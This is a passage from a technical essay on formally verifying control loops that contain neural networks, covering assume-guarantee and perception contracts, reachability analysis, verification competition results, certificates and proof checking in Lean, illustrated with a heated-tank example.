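Training does make one of the other failures worse, the one in which a rounding error changes the decision. A programmer who writes "switch off above 58" knows where that could happen. In a trained language model, it could happen wherever the top tokens have nearly equal scores, which occurs throughout the input range at points nobody chose.

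The third premise therefore holds about as well for a frozen network on its own predictable processor as it does for hand-written code. But a function with millions of weights can be determinate and still have no short description that an engineer could use when checking the rest of the plant.

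## Contracts: reasoning from the parts to the closed loop

A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. It can be useful without covering everything the component does. To keep the tank at or below 60, for example, an engineer only needs to know how hard the controller may heat at each reading. If every part has a contract, the engineer can try to prove the loop safe from the contracts alone. The fourth premise largely depends on this, because a plant is usually too large to check as a whole.

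### Assumptions and guarantees

Adding an assumption about the sensor turns the earlier rough summary of the tank's controller into a contract:

- Assumption: the reading r is always within 1 degree of the temperature x.
- Guarantee: the heating u never exceeds 10, and never exceeds 6 when the reading is 54 or more.

A component satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds in every run where the assumption holds. If the sensor is 5 degrees off, the controller can do anything without breaking this contract. The learned rule satisfies the contract easily, because clipping limits the heating to 10, and the rule has already reduced it to 3 at a reading of 54.

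*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions for combining contracts. A contract with assumption A₁ and guarantee G₁ refines another with A₂ and G₂ if A₂ implies A₁ and every run that satisfies the first contract also satisfies the second. For example, a contract that allows sensor errors of up to 2 degrees and limits the heating to 6 from a reading of 50 refines the one above. Any controller that satisfies the stricter contract can replace the old controller, and every proof that relied on the old contract still holds. Such replacements failed for the components with merges in the Brock–Ackerman example because their descriptions left out the order of events. A contract over ticks avoids this problem because it relates the inputs and outputs at each tick.

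Composing the contracts of two connected parts gives a contract for the pair. The combined contract guarantees that both parts satisfy their own contracts, and it assumes only what the parts don't provide for each other. Suppose the sensor is accurate to 1 degree as long as its battery is charged. The combined contract for the sensor and controller then assumes only a charged battery, because the sensor's guarantee provides the accuracy that the controller's contract assumes.

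### Proving the tank safe

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest rule for such proofs. The rule applies to a system divided into two parts, M₁ and M₂. If M₁ has the property P whenever the assumption A holds, and M₂ always makes A hold, then the whole system has the property P.

For the tank, M₂ is the controller and A is its guarantee. M₁ is the tank with its sensor, and P is the limit of 60. Suppose the tank is at 60 or below at some tick. There are two cases:

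- If the reading is below 54, the temperature is below 55. The next temperature is below 0.9 × 55 + 10 = 59.5.
- If the reading is 54 or more, the heating is at most 6. The next temperature is at most 0.9 × 60 + 6 = 60.

The tank starts at 60 or below, so it stays there at every tick. The proof uses only three numbers from the controller's contract, so it would also apply to a network with a billion weights, provided someone had shown that the network satisfies the contract. Kind 2's induction used the two ReLUs themselves, so a retrained controller would need a new proof.

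If the sensor error grows to 3 degrees, a reading just under 54 can mean a temperature just under 57. The bound in the first case then becomes 0.9 × 57 + 10 = 61.3, which is above the safe limit, so the proof fails. With this contract, the proof works only for errors up to about 1.5 degrees, because full heating is safe only below about 55.6.

The learned rule itself is still safe with an error of 3 degrees. At 60, the reading is at least 57 and the rule heats by at most 1.5, so the next temperature is at most 55.5. The contract is too weak to show this, just as it was with late commands. If the contract limited heating to 6 for readings of 48 and above, which the rule also satisfies, the proof would hold for errors of up to 7.5 degrees. So if one team tests the sensor and another tests the controller, both can report guarantees that are true but too weak to prove the loop safe.

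### Circular reasoning and the delay

The sensor's contract may depend on the tank. Suppose the manufacturer specifies the error of 1 degree only for temperatures up to 60. The tank then stays below 60 because the sensor is accurate, but the sensor's accuracy is guaranteed only while the tank stays below 60.

This argument looks circular, but it is sound because heating changes the temperature only at the next tick. Let P(k) mean that the temperature is at most 60 at tick k. Let Q(k) mean that the reading is accurate and the heating is within its limits at tick k. The proof needs three facts:

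1. P(0) is true.
2. If P is true up to tick k, then Q(k) is true.
3. If P and Q are true up to tick k, then P(k+1) is true.

P(0) gives Q(0), which gives P(1), and so on. No step uses a fact that the proof has not already reached.

Without a delay, the same pattern of reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the tank has two heaters, and each copies the other's power at the same tick. Each satisfies the contract "if the other heater's power is at most 3, this heater's power is at most 3". Applying the pattern would give a total of at most 6, but both heaters could run at 5 without breaking either contract, because each contract's assumption would be false. If one heater instead copies the other's previous power and starts at 3 or less, the total does stay at or below 6. A Lustre compiler's causality analysis would reject the first design and accept the second.

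Even with a delay, the tick-by-tick rule works only for safety properties, not for requirements with no deadline. Suppose each heater guarantees to switch off eventually if the other does. If neither ever switches off, both contracts hold, and there is no tick at which either heater violates its guarantee.

Continuous time has no next tick, but the argument still works if each guarantee lasts some fixed time longer than its assumption, because each pass around the loop then extends the proof by that amount. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg studied contracts for both discrete and continuous time in a 2018 paper, which *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) cites.

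### A network with no specification

Suppose the tank has only a dial thermometer. A camera films the dial, and a neural network reads the temperature from each picture. The guarantee "within 1 degree" is still short, but a proof would have to cover every picture the camera could take of the dial at each temperature. Nobody can define that set exactly, because it includes pictures with glare, steam or a fly on the lens. The set of all possible combinations of pixel values is easy to define, but most of them don't show a dial, so they have no correct reading.

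Engineers often assume that the inputs resemble the training data. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption and count it as falsifiable, because statistical tests can detect a shift. But the assumption is about the process that produces the inputs, and an unchanged process can produce an unusual stream by chance. No single stream can show for certain whether the assumption holds, so an observer can't output true or false for it, and a model checker can't use it in an induction.

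They also collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, published between 2014 and 2024. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Assumptions about neural networks were rarely explicit, and those that were usually concerned properties from training, such as a limit on how quickly the network's output can change with its input.

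*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient when the interfaces between components don't preserve the meaning the contracts depend on. In the tank's equation, for example, x is the temperature above the surroundings. If a new sensor reports the ordinary temperature instead and the surroundings are at −10 degrees, a tank at x = 60 gives a reading of 50. If that reading is taken as x, the contract allows full heating, which takes the tank to 64.

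### Working backwards for a taxiing aircraft

If nobody can specify the network in advance, an engineer can start from the plant's requirement and calculate what the network must provide. An early proposal, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), identified finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. Păsăreanu and colleagues later automated this step for an experimental system that steers an aeroplane along a taxiway.

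A camera photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues left the camera and network out of the model and divided distances and headings into ranges. They first checked that the system was safe with perfect estimates. Then they allowed any estimate at any time and marked as an error every state where the plane breaks a requirement. Working backwards, their program also marked the states from which the plane's next movement leads to an error whatever the estimate. Removing all estimates that lead to marked states leaves the weakest assumption. A perception system keeps the modelled plane safe if and only if its estimates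 satisfy this assumption.

The assumption allows the network to give many wrong answers. For example, if the plane is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and heading more than 11.66 degrees further right, the network may report any of three combinations of distance and heading, because all three make the controller turn left. Checking the network against this assumption is a more relevant test for developers than checking whether every estimate is exact.

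The plane's true position isn't available while it is moving, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also generated an assumption that uses only the sequence of estimates. With the finest ranges, the network had 303 possible outputs and the model of the controller and plane had 92,709 states. The assumption had only 301 states, and a laptop computed it in 82 seconds.

The true position is unnecessary because it can be calculated from the estimates. The modelled plane starts at a known position, the estimates determine the commands, and each command has exactly one effect. With the coarsest ranges, the assumption has seven states, one for each safe combination of position and heading that the plane can reach. A real plane in a crosswind could drift from the calculated position, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

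Păsăreanu and colleagues thought it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. They proposed a monitor that stops the system when an estimate violates it. To find out how often this would happen, they measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and added them to the model as probabilities. With the monitor in place, the plane never broke a requirement, but the probability that the monitor had stopped the plane approached 1 as the runs became longer. It rose more slowly with a more accurate network.

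A contract of this kind also doesn't show how dangerous a violation is. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the probability that the taxiing plane strays too far from the line. They used separate error rates for bright and dark conditions, because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The plane had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight ahead. Over 40 steps, the worst-case probability of an error was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark.

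They combine stretches of the journey much as contracts combine parts. Suppose a condition on the plane's likely positions holds before each stretch and, if no error occurs, still holds after it. If each stretch has an error probability of at most 1%, the probability of an error anywhere in ten stretches is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The bright and dark stretches can come in any order, so nobody has to predict the lighting.

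### Perception contracts

A perception contract gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of estimates that the network may output. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires conformance and correctness. Conformance means the network's estimate is in M(x) under every environmental condition the contract covers. Correctness means the loop is safe with any estimates from those sets. For the tank's sensor, M(x) is the range from x − 1 to x + 1, and the two-case proof shows correctness. The width of the range can also vary with the state, which suits a camera that is more accurate at short distances.

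Here too the reasoning seems circular, because the contract must conform in every reachable state, while the reachable states depend on the contract. Li, Yang and colleagues start from a very rough outer limit on those states. They can then use a contract that conforms within that limit to prove a much tighter limit.

Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A network finds key points on the runway, and a conventional algorithm calculates the aircraft's position from them. Their program builds a contract from sampled errors and computes where the aircraft could go. If any of those paths break the requirement, it divides the starting positions into smaller sets, removes difficult lighting conditions and repeats the computation.

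After 12 rounds, the program found a set of lighting conditions for which the contract was correct. Some of the excluded conditions were surprising, because glare hid the key points in normal ambient light when the sun was at certain angles, while in dimmer light the sun helped the network. Every landing met the requirement in 30 simulations under the accepted conditions, but eight of ten failed under the excluded conditions.

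Conformance was less satisfactory, with only 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates inside the contract's sets. The safety theorem requires all of them to be inside, so the proof is about an idealised network whose estimates never fall outside the sets. Li, Yang and colleagues calculate a statistical margin for such percentages, which is about one percentage point for this many samples. Strictly, their formula applies to a contract fixed before the samples were drawn, but here the samples also shaped the contract. The 30 new simulations are better evidence, with 98.6% of estimates inside the sets.

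In a second study, a simulated drone flew through a series of gates, and conformance on the sampled data was only 72.4%. All 20 flights under the accepted conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 under other conditions failed. The method seems good at finding where a system works, but this evidence comes from tests. Li, Yang and colleagues note that the conformance figure applies only if the system later meets the same distribution of conditions, which is the assumption that an observer can't check.

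### Contracts that hold with a probability

Engineers can also combine contracts that hold only with some probability. In ScenicProver, the evidence for a contract can be a proof, a set of simulations or an assumption with a stated probability. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. With ten parts at 99% each, the guaranteed probability that all ten contracts hold drops to 90%.

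Vin and colleagues tested the tool on a simplified emergency braking system with a radar, a laser and a camera network. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed in clear air, but the network has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three distances, which always lies within the range from the radar's value to the laser's. When both are accurate, the median is accurate too, whatever the network outputs.

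This covered 35% of the simulated situations without any testing, so the tool could use all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, it showed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bounds were 99.81% and 99.61%. Writing the braking proofs by hand took considerable time, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The proof assistant Lean checked both, so a mistake by the agent could not have produced a false proof.

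The comparison depends on sensor guarantees that Vin and colleagues assumed. They also simulated the camera network's output as the true distance plus a little random noise, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles a real network's errors. A bound of 94.59% still allows about one failure in 18 runs, which is far too many for a car. The median is perhaps the more useful lesson, because it needs no contract on the network when the other two sensors are reliable.

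### Does a contract only move the problem?

In the taxiing and landing studies, the proof covers everything except the network's behaviour, which was the hardest part. One can reasonably object that a contract only moves the unproved part into an assumption, where readers may overlook it. Making the assumption more cautious doesn't always help. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, point out that one can always choose an error bound large enough to contain every perception error, but this makes the result more conservative. For the tank's original contract, a bound of 3 degrees is already so conservative that the proof fails.

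People can test, improve and monitor a named assumption while the plant runs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use perception contracts this way for simulated cars that follow another vehicle. Their program works backwards from each estimate to the set of states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If a tank's temperature reading were 54 degrees, with an error of up to 1 degree, the controller would act as if the temperature were 55. The method prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where perception errors had led to one, and the corrected trips took only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the learned contract didn't match the network's real errors.

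Naeem, Seceleanu and Seceleanu, in *Contract-Based Runtime Monitoring for a Smart House Digital Twin*, monitor the assumptions and guarantees of each contract in a small model house. If a temperature reading violates an assumption, the twin's prediction replaces it. If the controller breaks a guarantee, a neural-network copy of the controller takes over. But both replacements are learned components too, and the temperature predictor doesn't account for whether the fan is on. The fallback keeps the house running but adds assumptions about four more networks, one each for the temperature, the fan, the warning light and the alarm.

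To be monitored, an assumption must also be about something the system can observe. The tank's controller can't compare its reading with the true temperature, because the reading is all it has. With a second thermometer, it can compare two readings. If both are within 1 degree of the true temperature, they can't differ by more than 2, so a larger difference proves that at least one is off by more than 1 degree. But if both drift by 3 degrees in the same direction, the difference stays small and the monitor detects nothing.

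The objection is therefore strongest for networks that interpret images. The tank's controller takes a single number from a known range as input, and its guarantee limits the single number it outputs. A program can calculate bounds on the network's output over that whole range, so an engineer doesn't have to assume the guarantee.

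## Proving a loop safe with a neural controller in it

Kind 2 proved the tank safe by passing the controller's two ReLUs to an SMT solver. Such solvers scale poorly to deep networks, and their running time can grow exponentially, as *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes. A common alternative is reachability analysis, which calculates every state the loop could be in at each tick and checks that none is forbidden.

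### From one set of states to the next

The analysis starts from a set of possible states, such as all temperatures from 40 to 50, and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate bounds on the network's output over the whole set.
2. Use them to calculate bounds on the plant's next state.
3. Check that the new set contains no forbidden state, then start again from there.

The exact reachable set usually has a complicated shape, so the program computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains it. If the simpler set avoids every forbidden state, so does every run of the loop. If it includes a forbidden state, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may never reach that state.

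Most digital controllers read their inputs at each tick and hold the command until the next. The closed loop is then a synchronous program, which the analysis unrolls into a chain with one copy of the controller and plant per tick. Each copy depends only on the state that the previous one produced. Between ticks, the plant follows its differential equation under a constant command, so a continuous-time analysis also has to enclose all the states in between.

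Suppose the tank has an exact sensor and starts between 40 and 50 degrees. The learned rule sets the heating to 10 at 40 degrees and 5 at 50 degrees, so the heating is between 5 and 10. The next temperature is at least 0.9 × 40 + 5 = 41 and at most 0.9 × 50 + 10 = 55. The middle column of the table continues this calculation.

| Tick | Controller and plant bounded separately | Link between x and u kept |
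|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 50 | 40 to 50 |
| 1 | 41 to 55 | 46 to 50 |
| 2 | 39.4 to 59 | 48.4 to 50 |
| 3 | 36.0 to 63.1 | 49.36 to 50 |

By tick 3 the set extends past the limit of 60, which is a false alarm because no run from these starts ever exceeds 50. The figure of 55 comes from combining a tank at 50 with heating of 10, but the controller heats that hard only when the tank is at 40 or below.

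The last column avoids this by treating the heating u as a formula in the temperature x. Between 40 and 60 degrees, u = 30 − 0.5x, so the next temperature is 0.9x + 30 − 0.5x = 0.4x + 30. Each tick therefore shrinks the range of temperatures to 0.4 of its width. The separate calculation adds the two uncertainties instead of letting them partly cancel, so the range grows by a factor of 1.4 per tick until the clipping takes effect.

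### Straight lines and smaller pieces

A network with hundreds of ReLUs has no single formula, but a program can enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. It then combines the lines into two linear formulas in x, one above the network's output and one below it.

For example, suppose the tank's state x starts anywhere from 20 to 50 and the controller is ReLU(30 − 0.5x) − ReLU(20 − 0.5x). The input to the first ReLU is always positive on this range, so its output is 30 − 0.5x. The input to the second, s = 20 − 0.5x, runs from 10 down to −5, so that ReLU bends inside the range. The line through its two end points, (2/3)(s + 5), bounds it from above, and any line αs with α between 0 and 1 bounds it from below.

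The choice of α affects how tight the bound is. With α = 1, the heating is at most 10, so the next temperature is at most 55. With α = 0, the heating is at most 30 − 0.5x, so the next temperature is at most 0.4 × 50 + 30 = 50, which is the true maximum. Both bounds are correct. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for the best slopes with gradient ascent, a method much like those used to train networks. It won the 2026 contest for checking networks outside any loop, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

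If the bounds are still too loose, the program can split the set. When it splits the range from 40 to 50 into ten one-degree pieces, even the crude separate calculation gives 45.5 to 50.5 after one tick. If it splits the set again at every tick, the upper bound never reaches 51. But ten pieces for each of 12 variables would make a trillion in total. Branch and bound keeps the number down by splitting only the pieces for which the proof fails.

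When a plant has several variables, the relations between them also matter. Suppose a plant has two variables, its possible states initially form an upright square, and each tick rotates that set by 45 degrees without changing its size. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight ticks the true set is back where it started, but a program that encloses the set in a new upright box at each tick ends with a box 16 times as wide as the original square. Many tools therefore use shapes more flexible than boxes, or polynomials with an error term.

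Another approach is to calculate the danger at every point of a grid, working backwards from the forbidden states. Lin and colleagues compared their grid method with NNV, a tool that propagates sets of states forward in time, on a simulated rover with three state variables. NNV's region of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The grid had 100 points per variable, or a million in all. At the same resolution, a system with 12 variables would need 10²⁴ points.

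### What the tools could prove in 2026

A yearly competition tests such tools on closed loops with neural controllers. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). The systems include cars, pendulums, aircraft and a docking spacecraft, and none has more than 12 state variables. Some benchmarks have several instances, with different controllers or starting conditions.

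The tool CORA reported on 23 instances, proving the requirement for 14, refuting it for seven and leaving two open. To refute a requirement, CORA looks for a simulated run that violates it. Ordinary simulation has numerical errors, so CORA encloses the run in a rigorously computed set before accepting it as a violation.

The table gives results for three of the tools, with running times for the proofs.

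| Instance | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | Open | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Open |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Open |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Open | No result | Open |

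No tool is best on every problem. CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces, while JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

The number of variables is also a poor guide to difficulty. Docking has only four variables and simple physics, but it has stayed unsolved for another year because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulations of docking looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew out of control. Balancing a pole on a cart is also hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof covers 500 ticks and accumulates error at each one. CORA's proof for the pole, one of the 14, covers only 40% of the starting range in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of the starting set by volume.

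The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but CORA took 2.3 seconds on the robust one and 411.6 seconds on the standard one. Standard training adjusts a network's weights after trying individual states. The robust controller's training used whole sets of states, much as a verifier does, and adjusted the weights to suit every state in them. Designers can therefore make a proof much easier by planning for it before they train the controller, an option they don't have with the plant's physics.

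Progress on the old problems has been slow. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues found that essentially the same instances were proved, refuted or left open. JuliaReach did become faster. Its time on the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### One calculation for network and plant

Some of these tools use one method for the network and another for the plant, which makes it harder to keep the link between them. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a program that uses linear bounds for both.

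CLIPPER lays a grid over each nonlinear part of the plant's equations, such as a car's speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. It uses the grid to calculate one flat surface above the function and one below. These surfaces have the same form as the linear bounds on a ReLU, so one calculation can run through the whole unrolled loop. CLIPPER first tries a quick analysis that draws a box around the states at each tick. Where the boxes are too loose, it carries the linear formulas back through all the ticks to the starting state.

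When the bounds still aren't tight enough, it uses branch and bound, splitting either the range of a state variable at any tick or a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases. It chooses the split that seems likely to help most. On the competition's benchmarks it never split a neuron, and most of the looseness in the bounds came from the plant. In one controller with 500 neurons, only seven could switch between on and off within the ranges that the first analysis found. For controllers this small, the plant's nonlinear physics seems to be the harder part.

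Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on 12 instances from the 2025 competition, after converting the plants to discrete time. They count 10 as solved by CLIPPER and eight by CORA, but these counts include instances where the requirement is false and the tool only computed a set of reachable states. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six instances and CORA in five. CORA was faster on three of the five that both proved. CLIPPER's clearest advantage is over the older tools it builds on, which support only four of the instances and took 3.5 to 1,000 times as long on those.

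None of the six tools solved the quadrotor or docking problems. CORA proved the quadrotor problem in 33 seconds in the competition, but the competition used the continuous-time plant, which is a different system from the discrete-time version.

### A different time step, a different verdict

Akinwande and colleagues made the conversion with forward Euler integration, as the organisers recommend. It assumes that the rate of change stays constant for the whole step:

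x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) Δt.

Three instances that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved in continuous time fail after this conversion. They are the single pendulum and two controllers for TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it.

Without the weight, the cart's position p and velocity v follow dp/dt = v and dv/dt = −p, so the cart swings back and forth with constant amplitude. But each forward Euler step of half a second multiplies the simulated amplitude by √1.25, or about 1.12. After ten steps, it is about three times the true amplitude.

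The requirement is to reach a position between −0.1 and 0.2 with a velocity between −0.9 and −0.6 within five seconds. Starting from the middle of the allowed range, the exact motion without the weight ends at a position of 0.21 and a velocity of −0.85, so a slight push from the weight is enough to reach the goal. With Euler's method, the motion without the weight ends at a position of 1.51 and a velocity of −2.21. The weight can shift that end point by less than 0.9, too little to reach the goal, so no controller could have met the requirement in the converted system.

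The pendulum has to swing to within one radian of upright by 0.5 seconds and stay there until 1 second. With the same neural network throughout, it does so when the physics is exact and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, but fails when the physics is replaced by Euler's approximation. It also fails if the controller reacts continuously, as the fourth competition tool, immrax, assumes, because a run from one corner of the starting set arrives too late.

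The tank avoids this problem because its tick equation is the exact solution of its differential equation. With Euler's method, a tank at 40 under full heating would reach 46.3 after one second instead of 46. Most nonlinear plants have no exact solution that an engineer could write down. If the twin of such a plant consists of tick equations, as a Lustre program does, the engineer has to bound the error of each step and include that bound in the proof as a disturbance. Alternatively, the engineer can use a continuous-time tool that encloses the motion between ticks. In either case, the specification has to state when the controller acts, because a proof for one sampling period doesn't carry over to another.

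### Twelve variables and a factory

The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers can handle much larger networks, including image classifiers, when they check a single run of the network outside a loop. In a loop, the network runs at every tick, and the errors from each run carry over into the next.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments on robot systems with up to 72 dimensions, in which neural networks could also serve as the plant model. This is well above the competition's 12, but a real plant has thousands of variables, so these tools are unlikely to prove a requirement for a whole refinery at once.

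A single heated vessel is a more realistic target. Its temperature, pressure and level might depend on a dozen variables, and contracts would specify what the neighbouring equipment may do. The engineer must then show that this equipment meets those contracts and that no variable left out of the model affects the result. Even then, the docking example shows that four variables can be too many if the requirement is awkward.

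### Cameras in the loop

When a controller takes camera images as input, the analysis has no well-defined set of inputs to start from. One workaround is to replace the camera with a generator, a neural network that produces an image from the true state and a few numbers that represent other variation. The generator and the controller together form one larger network with few enough inputs to analyse.

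Akinwande and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle. The generator makes a picture from the distance and four extra numbers, each no larger than 0.01. An earlier study had divided all distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 that were neither proved safe nor found unsafe in simulation. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, partly with a simple argument about stopping distances that needs no analysis of the network. The other 2,752 cells, more than a quarter of the total, remain undecided even though the car has only two state variables. The proofs also cover only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include effects such as glare on the lens.

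Lin and colleagues replace the images with an assumed bound on the error of the network's estimates. They proved that an aircraft taxiing by camera stays on the runway for 20 seconds as long as the errors are within bounds that cover 99.68% of those in a test set. The proof fails with slightly wider bounds. In their rover study, 10,000 simulations from each point of a grid missed many unsafe starting points that the worst-case analysis found. The simulations drew their errors at random, so they rarely produced a long run of harmful errors in the same direction.

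### Proofs with no end time

A reachability proof normally covers a fixed period, between 1 and 40 seconds for most systems in the competition, but a heated tank may run for years.

The analysis can sometimes stop early. After one tick, the tank's set has gone from 40–50 to 46–50, which lies inside the starting set. Every later set must therefore also lie inside 40–50, so the proof covers all future ticks. The separate calculation doesn't support this conclusion, because its first result, 41–55, extends beyond the starting set.

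One can also look for such a set directly, by finding a barrier certificate. This is a function of the state that is zero or negative at every permitted start, is positive at every forbidden state, and never goes from zero or below to a positive value during a run. For the tank, x − 60 works. With the late heater, the certificate must also depend on the stored command, as the induction did.

A Lyapunov function measures a distance from the target that keeps shrinking, which shows that the system settles down. For the tank with an exact sensor, |x − 50| is such a function. Between 40 and 60 degrees, each tick reduces it to 0.4 of its value, and below 40 each tick reduces it by at least 6 degrees. The temperature therefore approaches 50 from any permitted start, so it eventually reaches 45, which a proof that it never passes 60 could not show.

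For more complicated plants, researchers often train a second neural network to act as the certificate. A verifier checks the required properties over the whole region and returns any state where they fail, and training continues with those states added. Once the certificate passes, it is valid regardless of how it was found.

The check again takes the most computation. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates a fast method on six systems, but notes that the computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Better ways of discarding cases help somewhat. The α,β-CROWN team reports in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that a new one cut the time for checking neural Lyapunov functions by over half.

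Another test takes much less computation because it describes the whole network by one number, its gain, which is the most its output can change per unit of input. The test is then no harder for a deeper network. But *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) points out that this discards how the network and the plant work together. The tank's controller has a gain of 0.5, so we know only that when the tank is d degrees from 50, the heating is within 0.5d of the right amount. At the next tick the tank could be 0.9d + 0.5d = 1.4d degrees from 50, so the test can't rule out that the temperature runs away. The gain doesn't include the fact that the controller heats less when the tank is hotter, and leaving this out also produced the factor of 1.4 behind the false alarm.

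### Repairing a controller that fails

If a proof fails, the engineer has to change something, but blocking the command that would cause the violation may come too late. With the late heater, for example, a tank at 58 with a stored command of 10 will reach 62.2 whatever the controller does now, because the mistake was an earlier command.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that searches backwards for that mistake. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and give one fixed command in each. ReachECO runs a reachability analysis until some set of states leads to a violation. It tries other commands there, and if none is safe, it goes back a tick and tries again, checking one tick further ahead. Repairs for different failures may need different commands in the same cell, so a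 constraint solver looks for one command per cell that satisfies them all. Cells that need no repair keep their original commands.

On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. This took an average of 19 seconds when the program was given only the rule that collisions are forbidden, and two seconds when it was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable. The controllers' average score on the original task also rose. Kresse and colleagues also retrained controllers with a standard method, using only the rule against collisions, but none of these was safe in every test.

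ReachECO also proved three spacecraft controllers safe until docking. This suggests that the choice of controller matters as much as the choice of verifier, though it doesn't solve the competition's docking instance, which has a different kind of network.

In the third task, steering a car, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the proof failed. The proof succeeded after ReachECO changed 39 cells, which took 42 seconds. The simulated runs rarely reached some of these cells, and Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the analysis raised a false alarm. For an engineer who needs a proof, making a small, possibly unnecessary change to the controller may be less work than finding out.

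The method has so far worked only on systems with few variables. It also can't repair an ordinary neural network, because it needs the division into cells.

### Who checks the proof?

A verifier is a large program and may itself contain errors. In the contest for neural network verifiers, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. Rounding makes wrong answers harder to identify. Ladner and colleagues warn that a violation very close to the limit can appear or vanish depending on the details of the arithmetic.

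The mathematics behind a verifier can also be wrong. ReachECO relies on formulas that enclose the plant's motion between ticks. Kresse and colleagues derived these with the help of AI tools and then reviewed them by hand. A mistake they missed could invalidate the certificates. A proof assistant such as Lean removes much of this risk because a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it.

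Language models have made such proofs much less work to write. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) concerns a method for learning finite-state machines. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote several of the proofs, including those of the main end-to-end theorems, and Lean checked them all. An earlier model had used lemmas that didn't exist and left gaps in its proofs.

Researchers are starting to apply the same division of labour to control systems. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used language models to guide proofs about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous physics, such as cars, trains and aircraft. They completed the proofs for all five case studies, none of which earlier automatic methods could handle, and found working controllers for four. In *LLM2Cert* (2026),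 a language model proposes certificates and an SMT solver or Lean checks them. *TorchLean* (2026) provides definitions of neural networks in Lean, which a proof needs before it can refer to a particular network.

Certificates suit this arrangement because they are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. Lean can't verify that a theorem states what the engineer meant, so a person still has to check the statement.

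## Whether what is proved of the twin holds of the plant

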